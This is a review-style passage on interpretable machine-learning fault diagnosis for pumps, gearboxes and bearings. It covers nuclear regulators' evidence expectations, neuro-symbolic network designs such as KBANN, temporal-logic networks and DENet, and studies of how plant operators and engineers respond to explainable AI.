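Young and colleagues acknowledge that the right limits depend on a pump's age, so someone has to revise them as the pump wears or after an overhaul. They propose a later version in which analysts would identify false alarms and the system would adjust the limits accordingly. That could reduce false alarms, but it would not reveal faults that raised no alarm.

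The method has no procedure for settling disagreements either. If one engineer considers a 5% fall serious and another would wait for 10%, the spreadsheet can hold only one limit for that rule. The tolerance setting can blur the limit a little, but it can't record the disagreement. Because everyone can see the limits, the engineers could at least debate them, and the plant could run both on old recordings and compare the alarms.

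### What nuclear regulators asked for in 2025 and 2026

Black boxes could perhaps support a safety case after all. *Regulatory sandboxing* (ONR, 2026) describes how regulators and nuclear companies examined what evidence two proposed uses of machine learning would need. They found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with the existing rules. However, both uses involved classifying images, and ONR says the report is not a formal regulatory position. It also says few AI systems are in operational use in nuclear installations, especially in support of safety functions.

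In the near term, ONR expects each application to need its own framework of evidence, proportionate to the system's role and the risk it adds. A pump-diagnosis tool that only advises analysts might need little evidence. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR by the safety consultancy Adelard, lists maintenance prediction among the uses that could pose minimal safety risk. The operator would still have to show that the tool's failures cannot interfere with safety functions. Adelard warns that frequent false alarms can do so indirectly, by stressing operators. For an advisory tool, the consequences of a wrong decision are probably a better reason to demand an explanation than the safety case.

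Opacity matters more as the system's role in safety grows. British practice requires two kinds of justification for a computer-based safety system: proof of good practice at every stage of its production, and an independent assessment of the finished product. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains why a trained model makes both difficult:

- Nobody can write down the correct output for every possible input, so there is no complete specification to check the model against.
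- Engineers can't trace a design decision through to the model's behaviour.
- Correcting one error means changing the training data or the algorithm, which can alter the output for every other input.
- Tests cover only some inputs, and the model may behave unexpectedly between them.

The pump rules avoid most of these problems. The spreadsheet is the specification, each line can include the engineers' reason for it, and changing a limit in one rule doesn't change the other 36. But nobody can test every possible signal, so the step that converts signals to symbols still needs ordinary testing.

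An international exercise reached a more demanding conclusion about a closer use, detecting anomalies in a power plant's live data. About 30 regulators, plant operators, vendors and technologists met in Toronto in October 2025, according to *AI in nuclear operations*, a page from the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), and worked on a hypothetical system. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says the participants considered explainable AI essential for justifying safety, but insufficient by itself where the safety stakes are high. They wanted AI systems to "show their working" in a form that people can measure and audit, and they wanted the plant to keep several independent layers of protection in case the AI is wrong.

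One of those layers could be a set of rules. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the participants discussed checking AI output against fixed rules or physics models. Adelard similarly suggests using a neural network as the main model and a decision tree or rules to cross-check its decisions. Some gearbox researchers have instead built rules into the network itself.

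For pumps, such a cross-check would work best on the 37 known faults. If the network reported a fault and no rule matched, the network might be wrong, or it might have detected a fault that the engineers never listed. An analyst would have to look at the signals, because always trusting the network would make the check useless, and always trusting the rules would lose the network's help with faults that the rules can't describe. The analyst would also need some record of how often the network had been right in earlier disagreements.

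Readable rules need that kind of record too. In its guide, ONR expects verifiable evidence for the claims in a safety case, and a rule's readability does not show how often it is right. The sandbox report also warns that people can trust an AI system too much or too little, and says that clear explanations and visible levels of uncertainty help. The pump system gives explanations, but as Young and colleagues describe it, a rule either matches or it doesn't. A suction pressure just past the limit produces the same verdict as one that has collapsed, and the analyst has to open the chart to see the difference.

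## Gearbox and bearing networks with engineering knowledge built in

Rules running beside a neural network can catch some of its mistakes, but the network stays opaque, so some researchers build engineering knowledge into the network itself. Many of these designs are called neuro-symbolic because they combine a neural network with symbols people can read, such as rules and formulas. Interpretable designs are still a minority. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reliability Through Interpretability*, found 175 publications on explaining fault-diagnosis networks after training and just over 30 on making them interpretable by design.

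Knowledge can enter a network in four places:

- the inputs, where the network receives quantities an engineer would calculate, as in *Knowledge-informed deep networks for robust fault diagnosis of rolling bearings* (2024)
- the layers, whose units and connections can take the form of a rule
- the training penalty, which can grow when the network's answers break a rule or a law of physics
- the output, where the network can report a physical quantity along with its diagnosis

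### Writing a rule into a neuron

If a 20-tooth gear turns 30 times per second, its teeth mesh 600 times per second, so even a healthy gearbox vibrates at 600 Hz. A damaged tooth disturbs the meshing once per turn, which adds smaller peaks 30 Hz to either side. An engineer could write a rule: IF there is a peak at 570 Hz AND a peak at 630 Hz, THEN report a damaged tooth.

No single weight in an ordinary network corresponds to that rule. A network that takes raw vibration has to combine hundreds of readings to detect a peak at 570 Hz, and the weights that do this usually help to detect other things too. An engineer who wanted to add the rule wouldn't know which weights to change. Training could also undo a change made by hand, because it adjusts any weight when doing so would reduce the errors on the examples.

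Towell and Shavlik gave the classic solution in the early 1990s in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*. Each unit in their method, KBANN, subtracts a threshold from the weighted sum of its inputs and converts the difference z into an output between 0 and 1 using the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

For a rule with P required conditions, KBANN gives each condition the same weight ω and sets the threshold to (P − 1/2)ω. If all the conditions hold, their weights add up to Pω, which is ω/2 above the threshold. If one fails, the total is (P − 1)ω, which is ω/2 below it.

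The gear rule has two conditions, so with ω = 4 the threshold is 6. Both peaks together give an input of 8 and an output of 0.88, while one peak alone gives an input of 4 and an output of 0.12.

KBANN needs extra units when different combinations of peaks can indicate the same fault. Suppose peaks A and B together indicate a damaged tooth, and so do peaks C and D. If all four fed one unit with equal weights, A and C would give the same total as A and B, and the unit would raise false alarms. KBANN therefore gives each pair its own unit and connects both to a further unit with a threshold of ω/2, which either pair can activate.

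According to Towell and Shavlik, the untrained network classifies cases just as its rules do, but in a long chain of rules this is true only if ω is large. With ω = 4, a rule that needs two conclusions from earlier rules receives 0.88 from each instead of 1, and its output is 0.74. The next rule reaches only 0.48, so it fails even though every condition holds. Doubling ω to 8 keeps the output above 0.97 at all three levels, but makes each unit about six times less sensitive to small changes in its total input, so a bad rule is harder to correct through training.

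KBANN then adds any inputs the rules left out, fully connects neighbouring layers using new links with weights near zero, and trains the network on examples. On two molecular biology problems, the trained networks did better on new cases than methods that learned from examples alone.

However, training can change what a rule means. If it lowers the threshold in the gear example from 6 to 3.5, a rule that required both peaks now requires only one. Anyone who still reads the unit as the engineer's original rule will misunderstand the network. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore extracted new rules from the trained network. These rules closely matched the network's accuracy, though they may still disagree with it about individual cases.

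### Rules into and out of a gearbox network

Yu and Liu (2020), in *Knowledge extraction and insertion to deep belief network for gearbox fault diagnosis*, apply both steps to gearboxes. A deep belief network is a stack of layers that learn one at a time, each modelling the patterns in the layer below. The knowledge enters these layers as confidence rules, which Tran and d'Avila Garcez (2018), in *Deep Logic Networks*, write in this form:

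c : h ↔ x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₃

Here h is a unit in the network, the x's are its inputs, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and c is the confidence value, which is not a probability. For the gearbox, x₁ and x₃ could be the peaks at 570 and 630 Hz, and x₂ could be a sign of looseness, which would suggest a different fault.

To evaluate the rule, the program adds the conditions that should hold, subtracts those that should not, and multiplies by c. If c is 1.5, two clear peaks without looseness give 1.5 × 2 = 3. If looseness is present too, the result is 1.5 × (2 − 1) = 1.5. If nobody has checked for looseness, the program uses the midpoint, 0.5, and gets 2.25. An IF-THEN rule like those for the pumps would not give an intermediate result like this.

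Extraction goes in the other direction, from trained weights to a rule. Suppose a trained unit has weights of 1.6, −1.4 and 1.5 on these three inputs and 0.05 on a fourth. The rule above, with c = 1.5, summarizes the unit well, but it gives the three conditions equal weight, unlike the network, and omits the fourth input. In a layer with hundreds of inputs, many small weights could together change the output.

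A rule can also be easy to read but hard to understand. Rules in the first layer may use named measurements as their conditions, but rules in the next layer use the first layer's units, so one might read "unit 12 if unit 3 and not unit 7". An engineer would have to trace each unit back to the vibration to know what the rule is about. Inserted rules help because their units start out with a meaning, but training can change it. Tran and d'Avila Garcez leave fine-tuning, the usual final stage that trains all the layers together, out of their own experiments because it can break the separation between layers on which their rules depend.

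These papers use "knowledge" to mean both an engineer's rule about gear teeth and a rule extracted from a trained network. Inserting extracted rules may improve training and avoids the interviews that the pump engineers' rules required, but it adds nothing from an engineer's experience.

### A bearing network that is also a formula

*Interpretable Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with Temporal Logic Neural Network* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) goes further by making every step of the network's decision a piece of logic. Temporal logic adds "always" and "eventually" to the usual "and", "or" and "not", so a formula can describe how a signal changes. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* introduces the idea with a maintenance example, "whenever vibration spikes, pressure drops within 2 seconds".

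The network has five layers:

1. The input layer receives the signal.
2. The next layer compares each value with a threshold.
3. Each unit in the third layer checks whether a comparison holds always or eventually within some window, or in a combination of the two. A small network inside the unit chooses the window.
4. An "and" unit and an "or" unit combine these results.
5. A final "and" unit gives the verdict.

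After training on inner-ring faults, the network amounted to this formula (the weights left out):

◇[0,5] □[58,66] (x ≥ 0.05) ∧ □[14,31] (x < 0.3) ∧ □[45,52] (x < 0.04)

The square means "always" and the diamond means "eventually". The signal must stay below 0.3 from position 14 to 31 and below 0.04 from position 45 to 52. It must also stay at or above 0.05 throughout a stretch that runs from position 58 to 66, or that starts up to five positions later.

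The network's output measures the margin by which a signal meets or misses the formula. If values between positions 45 and 52 must stay below 0.04, a largest value of 0.03 gives a margin of 0.01, and a largest value of 0.05 gives −0.01. Ordinary temporal logic takes the worst margin, which makes it sensitive to noise and hard to train. This network instead averages the margins in a way that keeps the sign. For conditions joined by "and", if every margin ρ is positive, the result is the Nth root of the product of the terms (1 + wρ), minus 1, where w is a condition's weight and N is the number of conditions. If any margin is negative, the result is the weighted sum of the negative margins, divided by N. With weights of 1, margins of 0.2 and 0.1 give about 0.149, while 0.2 and −0.1 give −0.05.

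One failed condition therefore makes the whole result negative, as in a logical "and". As long as the weights are positive, the network and the formula classify every input the same way, so the formula is as faithful an explanation as the pump rules are.

The formula's physical meaning is much less clear. Chen and colleagues split each vibration signal into frequency bands, calculated a statistic for each and condensed the results into 128 values. The positions in the formula refer to this sequence, which the paper describes as closer to a spectrum than to a record over time, so an engineer can't look up position 58 in a bearing catalogue. The researchers say the formulas show that faults raise the energy in certain places, in line with how bearings fail. But around positions 15 to 25, the healthy signal can be larger than the faulty one. Values of at least 0.4 there can satisfy the formula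 for a healthy bearing, while the formula for an inner-ring fault requires values below 0.3.

Only the form of the answer is built into this network. It learned the thresholds and windows from data, and no engineer supplied or checked them. An engineer could instead choose values that have a clear meaning, as in the heating-system rule that the neuro-symbolic review translates into temporal logic: the room stays at least 2 °C too cold while the heating valve is more than 98% open, for over an hour, twice in a day.

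The test used 220 short signals for each of four conditions, which were healthy bearings and bearings with inner-ring, outer-ring or rolling-element damage. The network learned a separate formula for each condition, and each formula was tested on 200 signals. Average error was zero for healthy bearings and inner-ring faults, and 4.5%, or about nine signals, for outer-ring and rolling-element faults. The faults were artificial, the shaft speed was constant, and the training and test signals came from the same conditions, so leakage may have lowered the error. The four formulas can also contradict each other or all reject a signal.

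The paper compares its method only with two others based on logic. For rolling-element faults, the new network had no errors after 40 minutes of training, while one of the other methods needed 80 minutes and the second still had a 1.5% error rate. That is a good result among readable methods, but the comparison doesn't include an ordinary neural network, so it doesn't show how much performance, if any, is lost by making a network readable.

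### One readable layer

Other designs give only the first layer a physical meaning, for example by restricting its filters to wavelets, which are short oscillations with a known centre frequency. An engineer can then see that one filter responds to ringing near 2,600 Hz and another to ringing near 5,000 Hz, and can spot an absurd filter, such as one tuned to mains hum. But if later layers combine these filters in the usual way, the engineer can't see why strong ringing at 2,600 Hz led to a diagnosis of an outer-ring fault rather than an inner-ring fault.

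The temporal logic network has the opposite problem, because its decisions are readable but are based on obscure quantities. Deep Expert Network, a bearing design described in the neuro-symbolic review, comes closer to solving both problems. It calculates familiar signal features, passes them to a layer of fuzzy logic (logic in which a statement can be partly true) and prunes the result into a tree that shows the route from data to prediction. But the "expert" part consists of standard calculations such as the Fourier transform, and no expert wrote the rules.

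### A frequency to compare with the catalogue

In *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) leave the main network unchanged and add outputs an engineer can check. Their Diagnostic Evidence Network (DENet) takes 1,024 vibration readings and returns a diagnosis, an estimated fault frequency and a map of short bursts in the signal. The engineer can compare the estimated frequency with the one calculated from the bearing's dimensions and speed.

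The knowledge enters through the training penalty and comes back at the output:

L = L(diagnosis) + 0.05 L(frequency) + 0.02 L(bursts)

The frequency term is the squared relative error between the network's estimate and the value from the formula. For a healthy bearing, the target is the shaft speed. A network could match the formula's value by giving 76.32 Hz whenever it recognises an outer-ring fault, without using the signal's timing. To discourage this, the researchers stretched or compressed about half of the training signals by a random factor and changed the target to match.

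They tested four types of network on Paderborn bearings with artificial damage, at one speed, training each five times with and without the additions.

| Type of network | Accuracy without additions | Accuracy with additions |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 97.35% | 97.21% |
| Transformer | 97.63% | 97.46% |
| Two-way LSTM | 98.09% | 98.14% |
| The researchers' own design | 98.52% | 98.68% |

A transformer compares all parts of a signal with each other. The researchers' design processes the signal in both directions and at three levels of detail. The differences in accuracy are about as small as those between repeated runs, so the additions had no measurable effect. Chen and colleagues split segments rather than bearings between training and test, so leakage probably inflates every figure in the table.

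The extra frequency estimate did help to identify wrong diagnoses. In one run, the network reported a fault in 18,032 test segments and was wrong about 230 of them. Only 5 of 14,315 diagnoses were wrong when the estimate was within 5 Hz of the frequency calculated for the reported fault, compared with 205 of 1,339 when the gap was over 20 Hz.

Chen and colleagues suggest sending a diagnosis to an expert when the gap exceeds 10 Hz. On these data, that rule would have flagged 1,997 diagnoses, including 216 of the 230 errors, so about nine in ten reviews would have been unnecessary. The network's ordinary confidence score separated right from wrong diagnoses slightly better than the gap did, with an AUROC of 0.983 against 0.970. On a second dataset with three shaft speeds, the confidence score was clearly better, at 0.969 against 0.871.

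The case for the frequency check therefore depends on whether it catches errors that the confidence score misses. Among Paderborn diagnoses with confidence above 0.99, the 10 Hz rule flagged 905, including 7 of the 14 errors. An analyst would have to review about 130 flagged diagnoses for each error found.

A more serious limit is that the check doesn't apply to missed faults, and the network classified another 182 damaged segments as healthy. Extending the check to these would probably not help, because the frequency estimate for most of the missed inner-ring faults was also close to the value for a healthy bearing. The classification and the frequency estimate come from the same internal features, so they tend to be wrong together.

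It is also doubtful that the estimate measures how often the impacts repeat. Each Paderborn segment lasts 16 milliseconds, and outer-ring impacts are 13 milliseconds apart, so a segment often contains only one impact. Chen and colleagues think the network uses other cues, such as how quickly the ringing dies away. On the data with three speeds, its average error was 6.10 Hz, compared with 9.37 Hz for the best fixed answer for each fault type, so it does use some information about speed. But a network could reach almost zero error by recognising the fault type and speed perfectly and looking up the answer, so the result doesn't show that this one measures the impacts.

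An analyst with the whole four-second recording can do a better check by computing its envelope spectrum, which can separate frequencies 0.25 Hz apart and doesn't depend on the network. "Physically verifiable" fairly describes a diagnosis that an analyst checks this way, but it is a generous term for a comparison between two outputs of the same network and a table.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

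The part of DENet that makes the diagnosis is still a black box, so its results are only limited evidence that a network can be made interpretable without performing worse. Adding a frequency estimate doesn't restrict how the network tells faults apart, so there was little reason to expect worse performance. Restricting a network to rules or formulas is a harder test because it limits how the network can make the diagnosis.

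The results of such restrictions are mixed. According to the neuro-symbolic review, Deep Expert Network was slightly more accurate than the black boxes in its comparison. The Equation Learner, another design in the review, tries to remove connections until a short equation remains, but it often can't do so without losing accuracy. A convolutional network with physics in its training penalty estimated the condition of rotating shafts better than the same kind of network without it. This supports using physics, but the improved network is no easier to interpret.

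The review also says that learned models are generally more accurate than traditional systems based on rules or physics, which produce false alarms and need constant tuning. But the older systems are both readable and mostly unable to learn, so either difference could explain the gap in accuracy. The temporal logic network and Deep Expert Network are readable and can learn, so they are better tests of how readability itself affects accuracy.

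*Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (Nor, Pedapati and Muhammad, 2021) reviewed 35 papers on explainable methods for machine health and concluded that explainability does not affect accuracy, because every paper reported good results. This is weak evidence, since researchers rarely publish methods that perform badly, and many of the papers did not compare results with and without explainability. Some used only post-hoc explanations, which can't change a model's accuracy.

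When every method scores 97% to 100% on the same laboratory bearings, a real difference between them is hard to detect. A readable model could do better on unfamiliar machines, because its rules leave less room for memorising a particular motor's hum, or worse, because the rules are too simple. The results so far don't show whether a plant would have to give up accuracy to get a readable model.

### When the built-in knowledge is wrong

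Engineers can be wrong about their machines, and catalogue data doesn't always match the part the crew fitted. In KBANN, training can correct errors in the rules. Towell and Shavlik say that the inserted knowledge doesn't have to be complete or correct, and in their tests the method still benefited from rules containing a good deal of misinformation.

The same flexibility can make a correct rule useless. Suppose an engineer adds a rule for a rare gear fault that has never occurred in the plant's recordings, and the rule sometimes raises false alarms on healthy gearboxes. Training will weaken the rule to remove those alarms, and there are no recordings of the fault to counteract this. The network may end up more accurate on past data but unable to detect the fault, which it had no examples to learn from. Fixing the rule's weights would prevent this, but it would also preserve any mistake in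 the rule.

Engineers who add a rule to the training penalty must also choose how much weight to give it relative to the examples. If the penalty is small, the examples can override the rule, but if it is large, the network may follow a wrong rule even where correctly labelled recordings contradict it. The penalty applies only during training, so the network can later break the rule on a new recording without warning.

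In DENet, an incorrectly entered number could go unnoticed. If someone enters nine balls for a bearing that has eight, the calculated outer-ring frequency rises from 76.32 to about 85.9 Hz. If the mistake is made before training, the network learns to report 85.9 Hz, which matches the value used to check it. If the mistake is made after training, correct diagnoses will differ from the calculated frequency by about 9.5 Hz, just under the limit for review. In either case, an analyst who opened the envelope spectrum would find the peak at 76 Hz.

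### What the experts judged

Only the DENet paper asked people with experience of vibration analysis for an opinion, and they judged the maintenance reports that a language model writes from DENet's output. Three evaluators compared 100 pairs of reports. In each pair, one report came from a model given only detailed instructions and the other from the same model after extra training on examples. On a five-point scale, the evaluators gave the trained model 4.50 for technical accuracy and the other 3.54, with smaller gaps for readability and the usefulness of the recommendations. Unsupported statements appeared in 2% of the trained model's reports and 12% of the other's.

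The evaluators neither judged whether the diagnoses were right nor used the frequency check to find wrong ones. Part of the trained model's advantage came from recommending repairs without further checks when the evidence looked strong. That is sensible if strong evidence usually means a correct diagnosis, as it did for these laboratory bearings. On a machine where the network assigns high confidence to a wrong diagnosis, the less popular advice to verify first would be better.

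This neglect of the user is common, and researchers have mostly decided for themselves what engineers would find interpretable. Nor and colleagues reviewed 35 studies and found that people played very little part in them, and that almost none of the studies measured how good their explanations were.

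## Power plants, mines and a chip factory: what staff say they need

A few research teams have asked plant staff what they want from explanations. One project, EXPLAIN, ran from May 2022 to April 2025 with 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Its guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, draws on eight industrial use cases. In one, the engineering company ABB worked with the German power company LEAG on a dashboard that detects unusual behaviour in a power station and explains it to operators.

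### The anomaly dashboard at Boxberg

Four or five operators watch the 900-megawatt Unit Q of LEAG's coal-fired station at Boxberg around the clock. They follow alarms and trends in many signals, and when something looks wrong, a field operator goes to inspect it. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues (2024), in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, describe a dashboard and what operators thought of it.

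The dashboard uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its inputs and rebuild them. ABB trained it on data from normal operation, so it rebuilds normal signals accurately. When the plant behaves abnormally, the rebuilt signals are closer to the normal pattern than the real ones are, and the gap between the two is the anomaly score. If the gaps for a coal mill are 6 for motor current, 3 for outlet temperature and 1 for air flow, the anomaly score is 10, and motor current accounts for 60% of it.

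The dashboard offers five kinds of explanation:

- **Similar cases:** it highlights past anomalies in which the gaps had a similar pattern. If the last one was a clogged mill, this one may be too.
- **Feature importance:** a ring chart shows each sensor's share of the total gap.
- **Comparison with normal:** a graph shows the real signal next to the rebuilt one.
- **Context:** a list shows the alarms that the control system raised at the same time.
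- **Text:** a template turns the results into a short paragraph, which calls a score above the 75th percentile "very high", for example.

In September 2023, the researchers presented the dashboard to operators at a training centre and interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The five ranged from trainees with a few months' experience to operators with decades at the plant. They rated each dashboard element from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful).

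Operators rated feature importance highest because it would help the control room decide where to send a field operator. Most also gave the top rating to the comparison with normal values, since they have to look up a signal's limits by hand in the existing control system. The researchers had doubted that the alarm list would add anything, since operators already see every alarm, but the operators said it would save them searching for the relevant ones. They thought similar cases would help most when someone had already found the cause and written it in the log book. The researchers added the text later, at the operators' suggestion, so nobody rated it.

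These ratings are weak evidence of whether the operators trusted the network. They mostly valued information about the plant, such as an alarm list, which would be useful whatever method had detected the anomaly. Dix and colleagues point out that the dashboard goes beyond the usual aim of explaining a model's reasoning. The operators had also just heard the developers present the tool, and the study did not test whether the explanations helped them tell real anomalies from false ones.

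The sensor with the largest gap between its measured and rebuilt signals may not be the one nearest the fault. An autoencoder rebuilds each signal using information from the others, so one faulty sensor can distort several rebuilt signals. The ring chart correctly shows each sensor's share of the score, but a field operator who follows it could still go to the wrong place.

All five operators agreed that AI should alert them and never act by itself. They wanted to judge whether an anomaly was real. They also worried about a feature that let users reject anomalies, because a colleague who always clicked "object" could train the system to hide real ones.

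### Operators who mistook importance for cause

Feature importance did much worse in two other EXPLAIN use cases. In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) tested a forecasting dashboard with eight control-room operators from a copper mine and six from a pulp mill. The dashboard's neural network predicted copper recovery at the mine and the Kappa number, a measure of pulping progress, at the mill. A feature-importance chart showed how much weight the network gave each sensor.

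Most operators did not understand the chart at first. Those who knew less about AI often assumed that an important sensor measured a cause of the predicted change. They were puzzled that past Kappa values were important for predicting Kappa. Past values can help to predict later ones without causing them, just as today's temperature helps to predict tomorrow's. An operator who mistakes importance for causation might adjust the wrong part of the process.

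The researchers also covered the forecast with a piece of paper and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations. *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that only four used the explanations, while the others looked at the sensors they normally check. (The reported group sizes for this test add up to 13, although 14 operators took part.) At the mine, all eight struggled to find the information they needed because the dashboard left out sensors they normally use.

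The difference from Boxberg probably comes partly from the task. A field operator can use a list of unusual sensors to decide where to look without knowing what caused what, but someone deciding how to change a chemical process needs to know the causes. The testing method matters too, because the Boxberg operators only had to say whether the chart was helpful. A test with the score covered might have exposed similar misunderstandings there.

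### Nine maintenance experts and a set of invented predictions

Maintenance planners at mines decide each week which loaders, trucks and drills to bring in for service. In *Development and Usability Evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS Prototype*, Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin (2024) tested maintenance-planning software with nine experts from five Canadian mines. Five of the nine were supervisors, and most had more than 13 years in mining.

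During a video call, each expert planned a week's maintenance for an imaginary fleet of 17 machines, once with fixed service dates and once with predictions of how many engine-hours remained before each machine needed servicing. The researchers had written the predictions in advance, without a model, to imitate a reliable system.

The experts averaged 4.83 out of 7 on a ten-question scale of willingness to rely on the system. Seven of the nine followed its suggestions without questioning them. But those who generally trusted it also tended to agree strongly that they wanted a good way to monitor its decisions. One expert wanted to test the system thoroughly before trusting it, and another found the suggestions too unclear to rely on. Three said they needed more information, especially about staff, costs and parts, to judge whether the exercise's content was accurate.

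The experts then ranked four ways of presenting a prediction:

1. The remaining engine-hours alone.
2. The hours with a confidence score.
3. The hours and confidence in a sentence, with a recommended action.
4. All of this with a graph of the machine's likely remaining life.

Six of the nine ranked the graph first. Some preferred it even though they did not fully understand it at first glance, and two found it too hard to understand to be useful. The explanation people prefer is therefore not always one they can interpret.

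Robatto Simard and colleagues conclude that experts are willing to rely on predictions if they get suitable explanations, but the test doesn't show that their willingness depends on explanations. During the planning task, the experts saw only the hours and a confidence score, and most relied on the predictions anyway. The four versions differed mainly in how they presented uncertainty and what to do about it, and none gave a reason for the prediction, such as a rising temperature or a worn part.

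It is also easy to follow advice when a mistake has no consequences. The researchers acknowledge that the experts often made decisions less rigorously than they would have in a real mine. The researchers did not assess the quality of the final schedules, so the study cannot show whether this reliance was appropriate.

### Four engineers at Infineon

*Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0* (Mević and Krivić, 2026) reports interviews of about 15 minutes each with four process engineers at the chipmaker Infineon. The interviews were about virtual metrology, in which a model uses manufacturing data to predict a property of the product, such as the thickness of a thin film, so that the factory can make fewer physical measurements. Because the model predicts product quality, not machine faults, the answers are only indirect evidence about condition monitoring.

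Engineers commonly expected the model to run alongside existing procedures at first so that they could compare the results. They would trust it once it had proved itself, for example by reducing scrap. They also wanted limits on its use, alerts when it needed checking again, and confidence scores that reflected whether it had enough data. People would have to answer for any loss it caused, and management should decide in advance who would be responsible.

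Engineers in different jobs wanted different explanations. The two who run daily production wanted to know what was wrong, where to look and whether the system had detected a recent repair or a new product. The two who develop new processes were more interested in how the model worked and what would happen if they changed a setting. With only two people in each role, these could be personal differences.

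None of the Infineon engineers asked for feature-attribution scores, in contrast with Boxberg. But the Boxberg operators were looking at a finished chart that pointed to a place in their plant. The Infineon engineers were answering general questions, and people may not ask for a kind of explanation they have never seen.

Mević and Krivić conclude that explainability is a precondition for adoption, which is a stronger claim than the interviews can support. One question was whether the engineers would like to know how AI systems make decisions, and an engineer is unlikely to say no to that. One interviewee also suggested that several years of correct predictions could establish confidence, which implies that a good record might make up for some opacity.

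### Six different reasons for holding back

People often say "trust" when they mean one of several separate concerns. The table separates them and suggests what might address each one.

| Concern | Example from the interviews and tests | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Infineon engineers want to know why an error happened | A readable model or a faithful explanation |
| Unproven reliability | Infineon engineers want a parallel run | A trial on the plant's own equipment |
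| Unstated uncertainty | Infineon engineers want confidence scores | Probabilities checked against real outcomes |
| Accountability | Infineon engineers want management to assign responsibility | A written decision before the system goes live |
| Loss of control | Boxberg operators want AI to alert and never act | A person who makes the final decision |
| Poor fit with daily work | Copper-mine operators could not find their usual sensors | A redesign with the people who will use it |

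An explanation directly addresses only the first of these. It can help with some of the others, since a supervisor can justify an expensive stoppage more easily with evidence. But it cannot establish who is responsible for a wrong decision, or supply a sensor reading missing from the dashboard. The Swedish analysts described earlier also asked for explainable models, but thought better severity estimates would help more.

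Information about uncertainty does not always help operators, even when it is accurate. The copper-mine and pulp-mill dashboard showed how accurate past forecasts had been, but some operators mistook the ranges for limits within which they should keep the process. Even after the researchers corrected them, the operators generally did not use this information.

The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook similarly lists human control and long-term usefulness as sources of trust alongside explanation, and advises companies to consider explainability after achieving solid performance. It also warns that operators often don't distinguish between a model and its explanation. A poor explanation could therefore lead them to reject a good model, or a convincing one could lead them to accept a bad model.

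### What the EU AI Act asks for

The operators' wish to keep the final decision resembles a legal requirement for some AI systems. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee these systems during use.

In electricity, gas, heating and water supply, the Act's high-risk category covers AI that serves as a safety component, so condition monitoring does not automatically qualify. A tool that only advises a paper mill when to replace a bearing is probably not high-risk, but one whose failure could endanger people at a power station might be. The Act originally applied these rules from August 2026 to high-risk uses in critical infrastructure, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as some machinery. In November 2025, the European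 Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so operators need to check the current text.

Mević and Krivić cite the Act and Europe's data-protection law as establishing a right to an explanation of important automated decisions. That right protects the people those decisions are about, and doesn't give an engineer a general right to know why a model flags a pump as faulty.

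### How good is the evidence that experts distrust black boxes?

Technical papers often take this distrust as given. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) opens by stating that interpretability is essential for user trust. *Cost Efficiency and Cost Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance* similarly assumes that a lack of transparency makes it hard for decision-makers to trust a model's output. Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues write in *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?* (2023) that describing how inputs relate to outputs builds users' trust, but they do not measure that trust.

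Bobek and colleagues give a plausible reason why some explanations might reduce trust. LIME can explain very similar observations differently, which they say could confuse a wind farm's operator or maintenance manager. This claim also needs to be tested with people in those roles.

Such tests are uncommon. Brorsson and colleagues cite reviews finding that most explainable AI research leaves domain experts out of its evaluations. There does not seem to be a count for condition monitoring alone, but the machine-health review by Nor and colleagues suggests a similar pattern.

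A larger survey shows that worries about AI are common in industry, but it does not show that opacity causes them. *Acceptance of AI in the Workplace* (2025) cites a survey of 332 respondents in German manufacturing, in which 39% called employees' concerns a major obstacle to adopting AI and another 12% called them a very major one. These figures cover AI of every kind, and some concerns, such as the fear of losing a job, would not necessarily ease if a model had readable rules.

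The small studies don't show widespread distrust. All five Boxberg operators found the dashboard very helpful, and most of the mining experts followed made-up predictions without question. Some operators at the copper mine and the pulp mill even believed that the model could adjust the process itself, which it could not. The Infineon engineers did describe opacity as a barrier, but AI played almost no part in their daily work, so they were largely talking about a system they had not used.

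None of these studies tested whether opacity causes distrust, which would require giving similar experts two equally accurate systems, one readable and one not, and comparing their responses. The results better support a weaker claim, that many staff want to be able to check a model and overrule it, which people can want even from a system they trust.

### Does a track record matter more than an explanation?

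An engineer might reasonably not care how a model works if it has been right for years. Heinrich, Janiesch and colleagues (2025) give some support to this view in *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems*. They asked people with experience in industrial maintenance or engineering to choose what mattered most in a system that predicts the remaining life of aircraft engines.

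The participants compared factors two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (far more important), and the researchers converted the answers into weights that add up to 1. For example, someone who considers performance three times as important as effort and three times as important as transparency, and the last two equally important, would give them weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The actual averages were very close to this:

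| Factor | Weight | Most important part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.61 | Accuracy of predictions |
| Effort | 0.21 | Skill needed to set up and use the system |
| Transparency | 0.18 | Visual explanations of individual predictions |

Accuracy made up 0.55 of the total weight, or about 90% of the weight for performance. Visual explanations, the most valued kind of explanation, made up 0.14 of the total, or about 76% of the weight for transparency. Accuracy therefore counted about four times as much as visual explanations.

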